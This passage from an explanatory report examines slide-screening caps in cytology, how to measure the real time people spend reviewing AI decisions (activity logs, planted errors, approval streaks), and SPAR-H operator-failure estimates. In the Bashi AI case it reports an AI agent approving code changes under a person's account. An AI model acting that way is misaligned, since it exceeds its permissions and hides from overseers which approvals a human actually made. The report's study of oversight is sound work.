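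Most of the argument has been about cervical smears, also called Pap tests. A cytotechnologist, a trained laboratory worker, searches a slide of cells from the patient's cervix for abnormal ones that could develop into cancer. A pathologist also examines any slide the cytotechnologist finds suspicious. The laboratory can report the rest as negative, and in most cases nobody looks at them again. A hurried cytotechnologist who finds nothing will clear the slide, like a patent examiner who runs out of time, and the patient may not have another test for three to five years.

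### How the limit became 100 slides a day

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal ran an article headlined "Cut-rate Pap mills process slides using screeners with incentive to rush". Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, credits the article with opening the way to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that some laboratories had paid cytotechnologists by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. A quota of 200 leaves 2.4 minutes per slide in an eight-hour day.

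The federal rule on cytology, 42 CFR 493.1274, allows a person to examine at most 100 slides in any 24 hours, and those 100 slides must take at least eight hours. The average time per slide is therefore at least

$$\frac{8 \times 60 \text{ minutes}}{100 \text{ slides}} = 4.8 \text{ minutes}$$

Someone who examines slides for fewer than eight hours gets a proportionally smaller limit. In h hours the maximum is

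$$S = \frac{100 \times h}{8}$$

so a person who works at the microscope for four hours may examine 50 slides. This pro-rating turns a daily cap into a limit on speed. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories for the College, gave Paxton an extreme example. A laboratory that examined one slide a year could break the rule by finishing it in four minutes.

The cap applies to the person, so a cytotechnologist who has examined 60 slides at one laboratory can't examine another 60 elsewhere the same day. Each laboratory has to record each examiner's slides and hours. New York's law also requires cytotechnologists with several employers to tell each one how much they have already done that day. A similar duty would suit data annotators, who can take tasks from several companies on the same day.

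### Personal limits and the ban on targets

The federal rule lets no one examine more than 100 slides a day, and many people should have a lower limit. The laboratory's technical supervisor, a pathologist, must set a maximum for each cytotechnologist and reassess it at least every six months. The supervisor bases it on a second examination of 10% of the slides that the cytotechnologist called negative, and on a comparison of the cytotechnologist's readings with the supervisor's own on slides that needed confirmation. Under federal guidance to inspectors, a laboratory may not use a single limit for everyone.

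Bredt estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had a personal limit of 100 slides a day, so in practice most laboratories seem to have had a uniform limit. Perhaps nearly all of them could examine 100 slides accurately, but the checks may also be too weak to tell good cytotechnologists from poor ones. Suppose a cytotechnologist calls 95 slides a day negative, and 0.5% of those contain abnormal cells. Over six months, re-examining 10% of the negative slides would cover about 1,190 slides and find six misses, if the second person caught them all. A colleague who misses twice as many would have 12. Both numbers vary by chance, and about one time in ten the worse cytotechnologist would have no more recorded misses than the better one. Some supervisors also fall short of the requirement to set personal limits, under which federal inspectors cited one laboratory in March 2024 and another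 in February 2025.

The rule also addresses the danger that the maximum becomes a quota. The limit "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". This is hard to enforce because a laboratory can press its staff for speed without naming 100 as the goal. According to Elsheikh (2015), a pathologist at the Cleveland Clinic, some laboratories encouraged cytotechnologists to meet productivity "expectations". People didn't usually consider these illegal, because laboratories set them for each person and didn't demand a minimum number of slides a day. Moriarty had heard rumours of managers who told staff they couldn't go home until they had finished the maximum, though she knew of nobody who did this.

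Enforcement depends on laboratories noticing their own violations, and Bredt said he had never seen one do so. Laboratories checked that nobody had examined more than 100 slides in a day, but they didn't calculate slides per hour because their forms made that awkward. When he did the calculation himself, the violations completely surprised them. The penalty is strong, since the laboratory has to re-examine every slide the person examined that day, but it deters violations only if someone calculates the hourly rate.

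### Counting slides that a machine has searched first

In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and picks out 22 small areas, or fields of view, for a cytotechnologist to look at. FocalPoint GS, which followed in 2008, picks out ten. If the cytotechnologist sees nothing abnormal in those fields, the slide is negative, and nobody examines the rest of it. If a field contains abnormal cells, or there is a problem with the specimen, the cytotechnologist searches the whole slide by hand.

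Many people now review AI output in a similar way. Software chooses what the reviewer sees, and the reviewer can ask for more, but that takes longer.

The FDA set the limits at 200 slides a day for ThinPrep and 170 for FocalPoint, based on the manufacturers' evidence that staff could work faster with the machines. At 200 a day, a cytotechnologist has 2.4 minutes per slide, the same as under the old quotas. The two figures aren't equivalent, because the machine has narrowed the search to 22 fields. Even so, the cytotechnologist has only about 6.5 seconds per field, and less after loading the slide and recording the result.

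| Rule or practice | Slides in eight hours | Average time per slide |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas at some laboratories before 1988 | more than 200 | under 2.4 minutes |
| Federal limit, full examination by hand | 100 | 4.8 minutes |
| ThinPrep limit, 2003 | 200 | 2.4 minutes |
| FocalPoint limit, 2008 | 170 | 2.8 minutes |

The new limits included no rule for counting a slide that needed both a look at the fields and a full search. Some people counted it as half a slide because the machine was involved, and others counted it as a whole slide because a person had searched all of it. Inspectors from the College allowed 200 machine-assisted slides if the laboratory recorded them separately, but federal inspectors counted differently.

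In July 2010 the FDA settled the question. A slide on which the cytotechnologist looks only at the fields counts as 0.5, a slide searched by hand counts as 1, and a slide that gets both counts as 1.5. Gagnon (2012), in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*, writes the method as a formula. If F slides get only the partial view, M only the full search and B both, then

$$0.5F + M + 1.5B \le 100$$

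If a cytotechnologist handles 100 slides in a day, viewing 80 only partially and giving the other 20 both a partial view and a full review, the 80 count as 40 slides and the 20 count as 30, for a total of 70. Under the two older interpretations, the same day would have counted as 50 or 60.

The weights allow 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 minutes per slide, which leaves time for slides that turn out to need a full search. Without this weighting, every suspicious slide would take time away from the ordinary ones. Bredt reported an objection that has some merit: a cytotechnologist who has already looked at the fields has an impression of the slide and doesn't need the full additional 4.8 minutes.

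A commenter on the New York State Department of Health's *Proposed Pathology Standards* (2020) objected to a similar rule that counts some slides from other parts of the body as 0.5. The commenter argued that the rule lets laboratories push staff to meet artificial quotas, and wanted laboratories to be allowed to count such slides as 1, since some take a long time to interpret. The department kept the rule.

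### Where the numbers came from

The limit of 100 rests on expert consensus, according to *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), an FDA official's presentation to the committee that advises the government on laboratory rules. Moriarty said more bluntly that the original numbers had no scientific backing and that the pro-rating formula had never been rigorously studied.

The higher limits for machine-assisted work are based on studies that manufacturers ran to get their devices approved. These studies recorded how many hours each cytotechnologist worked and how many slides of each type they reviewed, but not the time spent on each slide. Elsheikh adds that they left out the time spent checking patients' histories and entering results, and that they calculated the daily rates from hourly ones. No cytotechnologist examined slides at the highest rates for eight hours. For example, a person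 who reviews 25 slides in an hour appears able to review 200 in an eight-hour day. With an hour of breaks and an hour of computer work, the same person would review 150, even without getting tired.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later timed 102 cytotechnologists on all three kinds of review, including slides that got both, so its results bear on the objection to the weight of 1.5. For slides searched entirely by hand, the median times implied a limit close to 100 a day. Gutierrez noted that regulators might have to lower the limit if they used the 75th percentile instead, the time that a quarter of the slides exceeded. A limit based on the median allows too little time for about half the slides. If the 75th percentile were 6 minutes, an invented figure, an eight-hour day would cover only 80 slides.

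These timings show how long people take, which may differ from how long they need. The 102 cytotechnologists had learned to work under a cap of 100 slides a day, so a median close to 4.8 minutes could partly result from the rule. To base a limit on evidence, regulators would also need to know how many abnormal slides people miss at each speed.

One review summarised by Elsheikh compared earlier studies of the ThinPrep system by the number of slides cytotechnologists handled per day, counting every slide as 1. It looked at detection of high-grade lesions, the cell changes most likely to lead to cancer. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. Between 60 and 103, the system consistently helped people find more of these lesions, and above 103 it didn't. This is evidence of where a heavy workload starts to affect quality, but the busiest laboratories may have differed from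 the others in ways besides speed.

In two further studies, one by Elsheikh and colleagues and one by Levi and colleagues, cytotechnologists were asked to work faster over three phases. As they passed 100 slides a day, they spent less time on each field, searched fewer slides in full, reported fewer abnormalities and missed a larger share of the abnormalities present. All of these changes were statistically significant. But each study followed only three cytotechnologists, and the fast phase always came last, so any other change over the period would look like an effect of speed.

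The study by Elsheikh and colleagues also suggests that cytotechnologists may have missed more at higher speeds because they raised their threshold, in the signal detection sense, for calling a slide unusual. Cytotechnologists have a borderline category for cells that look unusual without being clearly abnormal, and laboratories often test the women in this category for HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer. At higher speeds the cytotechnologists put fewer slides in the category, and a larger share of those women had HPV. Suppose an unhurried cytotechnologist labels 100 slides borderline and 40 of those women have HPV, whereas a hurried one labels 60 and 33 of them do. The hurried one looks more precise, at 55% against 40%, but has cleared seven women with the virus.

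For most of the misses in the studies of existing laboratory records, the software had picked out at least one field where the abnormal cells were visible, but the cytotechnologist passed over them. Directing a reviewer to the right place therefore doesn't ensure that the reviewer recognises what is there.

### The recommendation of 70

In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories using these machines average no more than 70 slides a day per cytotechnologist, counted by the FDA's method, and that cytotechnologists screen for at most seven hours a day. At those limits, a cytotechnologist has six minutes per counted slide, or three minutes for a partial view instead of 2.4. The 70-slide limit is an average across the laboratory, so one person may exceed it on some days.

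The figure of 70 slides a day is equivalent to the roughly 100 above which accuracy fell in the research, because the two count slides differently. The review of earlier studies counted every slide as 1, while the FDA's method counts a partial view as a half. If one slide in five also gets a full search, which counts as 1, then 100 physical slides count as 70.

The equivalence disappears when cytotechnologists stop asking for full searches. If a share r of the slides gets both reviews and the rest get only the partial view, a limit of 70 allows

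$$n = \frac{70}{0.5 + r}$$

physical slides. At r = 20% that is 100, but at 3%, the lowest rate Elsheikh found in published work, it is 132. A cytotechnologist who looks less carefully therefore gains a larger allowance. The society closed this gap with another recommendation, that at least 15% of machine-assisted slides, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results if that is higher, should get a full search.

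A minimum rate of full searches is an unusual safeguard that reviewers of AI decisions could adapt. An organisation might require caseworkers to open the complete file for at least one decision in seven, even when the system's summary looks fine. However, a rushed reviewer can meet the minimum by choosing easy cases, which take the least time to search.

Other professional bodies backed the recommendation. The American Society for Cytotechnology, whose members do the work, told the government's advisory committee that 100 slides a day was too high for machine-assisted screening and that 70 might be better. In its *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012), the society also asked for a full study of real working conditions, including time spent on data entry and breaks.

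The FDA's method still allowed 100 counted slides in 2016, when Gutierrez proposed giving each cytotechnologist personal weights in place of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The weights would start at the CDC's medians, and the software would update them from the person's own performance over the previous two to four weeks. This would suit people who are naturally quick or slow, but if "performance" meant speed alone, anyone who began to rush would get lower weights and so be allowed more slides. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a range taken from the CDC's data, which would limit this effect. Weights that also depended on re-examination results would address the problem better.

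### New York's lower limit

States can set stricter limits than the federal government. California limits screening to 80 slides a day, including California slides sent to laboratories elsewhere. New York also limits screening to 80 cervical slides in 24 hours, or 100 slides in total if the others come from elsewhere in the body. Screening 80 cervical slides in eight hours allows six minutes per slide. A laboratory director can raise the limit to 96 for an experienced cytotechnologist who has proved accurate and examines only cervical slides.

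The state's public health law used to set a numerical limit. Justia's *Clinical Laboratories and Cytotechnologists Examining Pap Smears* (2022) allowed 80 one-slide cases or 50 two-slide cases a day and let regulators raise the limit by up to 20%, which is where the 96 came from. New York State Senate's *Clinical laboratories and cytotechnologists examining Pap smears* (2024) contains no number and requires only that the state's standards be at least as strict as the federal ones.

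In August 2026 the New York State Department of Health proposed to use that freedom. Its *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) would raise the limit to 100 cervical slides in eight hours of examining slides, matching the federal cap, and remove the separate standard that allows 96. For someone who spends seven hours a day at the microscope, the maximum would rise from 70 slides to 87, and the average time per slide at that maximum would fall from 6 minutes to 4.8.

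Wadsworth Center's *Laboratory Standards*, a page from the department's public health laboratory, gave September 4, 2026 as the deadline for comments on the proposal. Two days earlier, the state adopted a wider revision of its laboratory regulations, but the changes that Wadsworth Center lists don't include the slide limit. The proposal was still undecided at that point, and the standard remained 80 slides.

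It is hard to say whether 100 slides a day would be less safe than 80, because none of the studies Elsheikh describes compares the two for people who search the whole slide by hand. The change would affect every laboratory at once, so it would be a good opportunity to find out. Laboratories already re-examine 10% of negative slides, and the department could compare the share of missed abnormalities in the year before the change and the year after. Even a modest rise would show up across a whole state, though not in the figures for one cytotechnologist.

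### Limits on an average and limits on each item

A cap on daily volume guarantees only an average time per slide. A cytotechnologist could spend two minutes on each of 75 slides and 13 minutes on each of the other 25, and finish in just under eight hours. That is sensible if the 25 are the difficult slides, but dangerous if they are the first 25 of the day and the cytotechnologist rushes the rest before closing time. The daily record of slides and hours is the same in both cases.

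Poultry inspection in the United States instead caps the speed of the slaughter line. This protects each bird equally, because all pass the inspector at the same pace, but inspectors can give a doubtful bird extra time only by slowing or stopping the line. For decisions that vary as much as benefit claims, a daily cap is probably better, because it lets reviewers decide how to divide their time. The working-time limits in airport screening and the hourly recommendations for radiologists don't show whether legal daily caps protect quality either, since the screening limits restrict the length of a session and the radiology recommendations are not law.

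A cap works best against extreme speed. Under a limit of 100 a day, the Cigna doctor who denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022 could have signed at most 5,900, even if she had worked all 59 days. A regulator could have enforced the limit by counting her reviews, without judging their quality. A legal cap also protects a careful laboratory from competitors that would undercut it by reading faster.

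Moriarty believed that workload limits were one of the main reasons cytology improved after 1988. She may be right, because the limit at least halved the pace at the worst laboratories. But laboratories also began to re-examine old slides, most changed the way they prepare slides, and many added HPV tests. According to Bredt, a number of laboratories and field directors felt that 100 slides a day was too many for anyone, while some pathologists and medical directors thought that certain cytotechnologists might work better above that limit because they get into a rhythm.

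Caps on the review of AI decisions would run into the counting problem sooner than the caps in cytology did. At the software company whose developers doubled their output, the typical change also became about three quarters longer, so a limit on the number of changes per reviewer would have allowed each reviewer much more code than before. Regulators took from 2003 to 2010 to agree on how to count a machine-assisted slide, and AI products change much faster than that. An organisation could weight items by length and risk, as the FDA weighted slides, but it would have to revise the weights with every major change to the system.

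An employer can also meet a cap by reviewing fewer decisions. Laboratories couldn't easily do this, because someone had to examine every smear. The software company had no such duty, and the share of changes with any human review fell as volume grew. A cap on each reviewer's daily volume would probably have lowered that share further. A cap therefore also needs a rule about which decisions a person must review. Under both rules, an employer facing more AI decisions would have to hire more reviewers, slow the system down or let a visible backlog grow.

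Even then, a cap only makes time available, and reviewers may not use it. Moriarty suggested first choosing the sensitivity, the share of abnormal slides the laboratory wants to catch, and then setting the limit at the workload where people achieve it. If that took 40 slides a day, she said, the limit should be 40, which would allow 12 minutes per slide. A reviewer could still look at the screen for one minute and spend the other 11 on something else. The laboratory's daily totals would not show this, because they record only hours worked and slides finished.

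## How can the time really spent on each AI decision be measured?

Organisations that review AI decisions can usually learn more about reviewing time than a laboratory can from its daily totals, because their reviewers work on a screen and the software can record when they open an item, what they look at and when they decide. But every way of calculating time per item from these records miscounts something, and for short reviews the error can be as long as the review itself.

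### From the length of the shift to the time for the evidence

The crudest method divides the length of the shift by the number of items. Someone who decides 1,500 items in eight hours, the load that content moderators in India described, has 19.2 seconds for each. This figure counts lunch, meetings and form-filling as examination. Subtracting them gives the effective review time:

$$t = \frac{H - B}{n} - o$$

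H is the length of the shift, B is the time the reviewer spends away from the queue during it, n is the number of items, and o is the overhead per item. An hour of breaks and an assumed five seconds per item for loading and form-filling greatly reduce the 19.2 seconds. The catch rates come from the illustrative time-accuracy curve.

| What the calculation subtracts | Time per item | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
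| Nothing | 19.2 s | 24% |
| An hour of breaks | 16.8 s | 18% |
| The breaks and 5 s of overhead per item | 11.8 s | 5% |

The curve assumes ten seconds of dead time, and many posts take less than that to understand, so these figures aren't estimates for the Indian moderators. But small timing errors matter a lot when reviews are this short. If the overhead were three seconds instead of five, the reviewer would have 13.8 seconds and catch 11% of errors, twice as many as before.

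Even a crude average of time per decision can show that a workload is impossible, as long as the hours include any unpaid work. It did so for the Cigna doctor who denied 121,000 claims.

### Which two events start and stop the clock?

Review software usually records when a person opens an item and when they decide on it. The time between the two, or open-to-decision time, is close to what content moderation teams call review time. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), defines review time, or handling time, as the time taken to review and make a decision on each piece of content. Response time runs from a user's report to the decision and is mostly time spent waiting in the queue. Time to action starts even earlier, when someone uploads the post.

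Companies don't use these names consistently. According to TSPA's *Common Types of Data in Trust & Safety*, review time may include time spent waiting in queues or cover only the time the reviewer is actively working. An analyst who receives a column labelled "review time" therefore has to ask which events mark its start and end.

Counting the time an item waits in a queue as review time can reverse a study's conclusion. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents on GitHub. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the median time from the opening of a pull request (a proposed code change) to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. If this were all review time, it would suggest that people had become much more careful. But their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they wrote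 22% fewer comments on the code in their latest tenth of reviews than in their earliest. Yu and colleagues think that requests waited longer in the queue and then received less attention. This is plausible, but they didn't measure active review time or code quality, and better code would also have led to more approvals and fewer comments.

TSPA notes that teams often monitor the percentage of cases that exceed a target time, which identifies slow reviews. A team worried about rubber-stamping needs to count the decisions made too quickly for anyone to have read the item.

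### Cutting out idle time

The time between opening a file and deciding on it includes any phone call the reviewer took in between. To measure only active time, software can record clicks, keystrokes, scrolling, which documents the reviewer opens and which window is in front, then subtract the periods with no activity.

Hospitals have long experience measuring time spent on tasks from software logs, because certified patient-record software in the United States must log who views or changes a record. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviews 102 studies based on such logs. Epic, a large vendor, counts time only when the gaps between logged actions are shorter than five seconds. Cerner, another large vendor, accepts gaps of up to 45 seconds, and also counts any minute with enough typing, clicking or mouse movement. Researchers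 who wrote their own rules allowed gaps of 30 seconds to five minutes.

The choice of cut-off can decide which reviewers look diligent. In the hypothetical table below, a gap longer than the cut-off counts as zero.

| What the reviewer does | 5-second cut-off | 45-second cut-off | 5-minute cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads for 40 s, turns the page, reads for 20 s, decides | 0 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Scrolls every 3 s for a minute without reading | 60 s | 60 s | 60 s |
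| Opens the file, takes a 4-minute call, approves | 0 s | 0 s | 240 s |

The shortest cut-off counts idle scrolling but leaves out time spent reading without scrolling, while the longest counts a phone call as review. A cut-off of 45 seconds works here but would fail for someone who spends two minutes on a dense page. Setting the cut-off for each page by its word count would be better. Seventeen of the studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed warned that logs may undercount the work, for example when clinicians read without clicking, and six warned of overcounting.

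A measure designed for writing can miss all the time spent checking. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a trial of AI help with medical notes, excluded any time after the last keystroke so that a doctor who had finished typing and was talking to a patient would not be counted as editing. But if a doctor corrects one word of a draft and then rereads all of it, the rereading is not counted either.

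Organisations should test their logs against a sample of screen recordings. Of the 102 studies, eight reported any validation, and only one of those used screen recordings. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared logs with an observer's notes on 101 clinic visits and found that times for events such as logging in typically differed by a fraction of a minute. That difference hardly matters for a doctor's appointment, but it could be longer than a moderator spends on an item.

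Eye tracking can show whether a reviewer read an item or only scrolled through it, which a click log can't. A camera near the screen records where the reviewer's eyes point. It has to be adjusted for each person, and reviewers who know their eyes are being tracked may read more carefully than usual, so it suits a sample of items better than a whole queue. Where people look is also an imperfect measure of what they notice. They can look straight at an error without recognising it, as readers of chest X-rays did, or sense an error they haven't located, as radiologists did with mammograms.

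### Batches, open windows and work done elsewhere

Simple timing methods give wrong results when reviewers approve items in bulk. Suppose a reviewer opens 50 files at 9:00 and approves them all at 9:10. Measuring from opening to decision gives ten minutes per file, or more than eight hours in total. Measuring the gaps between decisions gives ten minutes for the first file and zero for the other 49. Software can avoid both errors by counting time for an item only while the reviewer has it in front of them, and by marking batch approvals with the batch size. If a reviewer approves an item without opening it, its effective review time is zero.

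Time is also counted twice when a reviewer has several windows open. *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* used hospital logs to count how often clinicians moved from one patient's chart to another. An analyst could use the same logs to assign each stretch of time to a single chart. Some error would remain if a reviewer read a document on one monitor while the cursor was on another.

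Quick approvals sometimes follow a long examination, but their timestamps don't show whether they did. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of software development at Bashi AI, the London startup where Manji is technical lead. One engineer approved eight related changes within ten minutes, each with a written review of at least 459 characters. An engineer there told Manji that AI agents draft such reviews and that a person then checks the agents' findings. The eight changes could have been approved after an hour of checking or with no checking at all.

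An approval recorded under a person's account may come from an AI agent. For 71 of the 263 changes that entered the product's main branch between October 3 and 16, 2026, the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. He kept no record of which approvals he had decided on himself. A program can open a file, wait a minute and approve it, so time logs are meaningful only if agents can't use reviewers' accounts. Manji recommends giving agents separate identities and letting only people approve changes.

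Logs also undercount time when reviewers work outside the tool, as *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* notes of doctors who treat patients away from the screen. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 code reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time they took, with 1 meaning the most. Running the code or exploring how it behaves had an average rank of 5.98 for changes written by people and 4.91 for changes written by AI, while writing feedback ranked lower for AI changes. These rankings rely on memory, but they suggest that the log of a review page misses more of the work when AI wrote the code. They also weaken the case that reviewers who comment less are checking less.

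The unlogged work may be the most valuable part of a review. One of Manji's engineers ran a test on their own machine and found that it failed in three of five runs, although it had passed the automatic checks. An organisation can measure some of this time from the logs of other tools, or let reviewers enter it themselves, though such entries are easy to inflate.

Review time also needs to be measured separately for each kind of decision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers about the actions their coding agents ask permission to take. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Long code reviews are therefore poor evidence that developers read the permission requests.

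### Two reviewers with the same average

Even perfect timing misleads managers if they see only the average. Suppose two reviewers each average 34.3 seconds of effective review time per item. One spends 34.3 seconds on every item and, on the illustrative curve, catches 50% of errors. The other spends 2 seconds on half the items and 66.6 on the rest, catching none of the errors in the fast half and 76% in the slow half, or 38% overall if errors are spread evenly. The second reviewer catches fewer because adding 32 seconds to an item raises the catch rate less than removing 32 seconds lowers it.

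The uneven reviewer could still be the better one. If three quarters of the errors were in the half that got 66.6 seconds, the catch rate would be 57%. Managers can use the distribution to choose which decisions to look at, but they then have to find out whether the quick ones were easy.

A few long gaps can also hide many quick decisions. One file left open for an hour adds 36 seconds to the average open-to-decision time of 100 items. Managers therefore need the whole distribution, or at least several points on it, such as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles that Gutierrez reported for the time cytotechnologists spent on slides. They also need the share of decisions made within a few seconds of opening the item, ideally for each type of item and hour of the day.

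### Planting errors to find out what the time achieves

A very short review time can show that no real examination took place, but reviewers can also spend a long time on an item without really examining it. To learn what review time achieves, an organisation has to plant errors and record how long reviewers spend on each one and whether they catch it.

Airports have long used threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags. When a screener pressed the alarm button, the system immediately revealed whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener had to examine the bag again without it.

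Screeners' scores on planted images predicted how well they found real objects in the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. The odds of finding the item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in a screener's score. But screeners found a larger share of planted images than of real test items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would stop 90% of real threats.

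Part of the gap probably arises because some planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found that screeners considered about a third of the images at one airport unrealistic. Screeners may also recognise images they have seen before. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images when the average score nears 90%, because the scores then no longer separate good screeners from weak ones. In Britain, QinetiQ checks the quality of planted images for the aviation regulator and the transport ministry, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

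An organisation that reviews AI decisions could examine a random sample of them with ample time to find mistakes its system has made. It could then recreate those mistakes in other files and plant them among the real ones. Each planted file should look like the rest, arrive through the same queue and never appear twice to the same person. Any outside register that reviewers consult needs a matching entry, or a quick search will reveal that the file is fake. The software must also cancel the decision on each planted file, so that a refusal never reaches a real claimant.

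Two tests of AI systems that review scientific papers have designs that could also be useful for testing human reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) made four copies of each paper. One was clean, to measure false alarms. The other three each contained the same four types of error, and each type was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. If all the planted errors were blatant, reviewers would look better than they are.

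Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may also find omissions harder to catch, since there is nothing on the page to notice, so a test set with planted errors should include missing facts as well as wrong ones.

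### How many planted errors are enough?

If reviewers catch a share c of n planted errors, the margin of error on the catch rate is roughly

$$\pm\, 2\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate probably lies between 72% and 88%. Narrowing that range to four points either way takes 400 planted errors. A reviewer who handles 400 items a day, one in a hundred of them planted, would see four planted errors a day and reach 100 in 25 working days. At 72 seconds each, checking those four would take less than five minutes a day. A team of ten would reach 100 in two and a half days, so a catch rate for the whole queue takes much less review time to measure than one for each person.

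Judging individual screeners takes more data than comparing groups. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that level took 214 images on average. In the last half-year of the study, more than four in five screeners had seen too few images to reach 0.8.

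An organisation can calculate the catch rate separately for short and long reviews if it has around 100 seeded errors in each time band and assigns the time limits at random. Logs of opened documents can help explain why errors were missed. Suppose reviewers miss 40 seeded errors, 30 of them in documents that nobody opened. More time or a smaller quota might help with those 30. Training or a clearer screen might help with the other ten, which were on pages the reviewer had seen.

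### Approval rates and disagreement

Organisations that can't yet plant errors can look at how often reviewers agree with the system, but an approval rate means little without the system's error rate. If 2% of the system's decisions are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors has about a 0.2% chance of approving 400 items in a row, so such a streak looks suspicious. If only 0.2% are wrong, the same reviewer would approve all 400 about half the time.

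Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals for a second look. This is an easy way to choose which decisions to recheck, provided that the organisation sets the length of the run according to the system's error rate. Reviewers need to know the error rate too. According to Data Protection Report (2019), a law-firm blog, Britain's data protection regulator advises that training should give reviewers a sense of how often the system could be wrong. The regulator's guidance, ICO's *Human review*, also suggests logging every override with the reviewer's reasons, which would help to tell real objections from random ones.

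Disagreement between reviewers can be another sign of haste. TSPA uses "consistency" to mean the rate at which people make the same decision on the same content. Low consistency can also come from vague rules, and high consistency is weak evidence of careful review, since two people who approve everything will always agree.

Sending the same items to two reviewers separately is more informative if someone checks that the errors they stop are real. Suppose the first reviewer stops 30 real errors and the second stops 20, with 10 in common. The first caught 10 of the second's 20, which suggests the first catches 50% of errors. The second caught 10 of the first's 30, which suggests a rate of 33%. Together they stopped 40 errors, and these rates imply a total of 60, so 20 got past both. This estimate of missed errors is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same subtle errors, which is likely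 when they work from the same screen.

### Reviewers who wait and employers who watch

Time logs are most reliable when nobody's pay or job depends on them, because reviewers who know that quick decisions attract attention can open a file, wait and then approve it. If managers flag every decision under 20 seconds, the log may soon show a cluster at 21 or 22. Active time is only slightly harder to fake, since reviewers can scroll up and down without reading.

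Seeded errors are much harder to game, since waiting doesn't help anyone find them. Reviewers could raise their scores by rejecting more items, so the organisation must also count false alarms. They could also learn to recognise the seeded files, or come to treat anything suspicious as a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is harmless once the system tells them it added no threat. This is one reason they don't regard projected images as a replacement for covert tests. Reviewers of AI decisions could make the same mistake, which is an argument for delaying the feedback.

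The objection that such measurement is surveillance is serious, because a log of clicks, pauses and open windows also records in detail how a person works, and an employer could use it to raise the quota. Even so, EDPS (2026), in a checklist for human intervention, advises organisations to document their oversight properly in every case. According to DLA Piper, the checklist includes decision logs, audit trails and management metrics. But ICO's *What do we need to do if we use monitoring tools* points out that British data protection law also covers automated decisions about workers. If software dismissed a reviewer for approving too quickly, the employer would be making a decision without meaningful human involvement, which is what the reviewer was there to prevent.

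A safety analysis requires much less personal data than a manager might want. If the software assigns items to reviewers at random, the catch rate that matters is the whole queue's. If nine reviewers each catch 80% of errors and a tenth catches none, the queue's rate is 72%, and an analyst can use that figure without knowing anyone's name. Review times can carry codes instead of names, which still lets the analyst see that one person decides each item in two seconds. The organisation can limit screen recordings and eye tracking to short, announced samples. It would need to identify someone only to offer training or to investigate a pattern as extreme as two-second decisions, and it should first check whether the quota left that person time to decide more slowly.

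## When do safety engineers refuse to count on a person who has too little time?

Once an organisation knows how long its reviewers spend on each item, it has to decide how far to rely on reviews done in that time. Nuclear and chemical engineers have faced a similar question for decades, because some of their plants depend on an operator responding to an emergency before it does serious damage. If the operator has too little time, the engineers do not count on the response.

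### A failure probability of 1

Risk analysts at the NRC use a method called SPAR-H to estimate how often plant operators fail. It divides a task into diagnosis, which covers all the thinking, and action, such as turning a switch. In the method's 2005 manual, Gertman and colleagues set a base failure probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst multiplies each by factors for the working conditions, including stress, training, complexity and time. For diagnosis, the time factor is:

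| Time available for diagnosis | Multiplier | Failure probability if other conditions are normal |
|---|---|---|
| Less than required | None; the probability is 1 | 1 |
| Equal to the time required | 10 | 0.1 |
| Slightly more than required | 1 | 0.01 |
| Up to twice the time required, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| More than twice the time required, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Suppose an operator has 20 minutes between an alarm and the start of damage. Closing the right valves takes 5 minutes, which leaves 15 for working out what has gone wrong. If a proper diagnosis takes 15 minutes, the chance of failure is

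$$0.01 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 1 = 0.101$$

With 25 minutes in total, the time factor for diagnosis would be 1 and the chance of failure would be 0.011. With 18 minutes, only 13 would remain for a diagnosis that takes 15, so the analyst would record failure as certain, however experienced the operator was.

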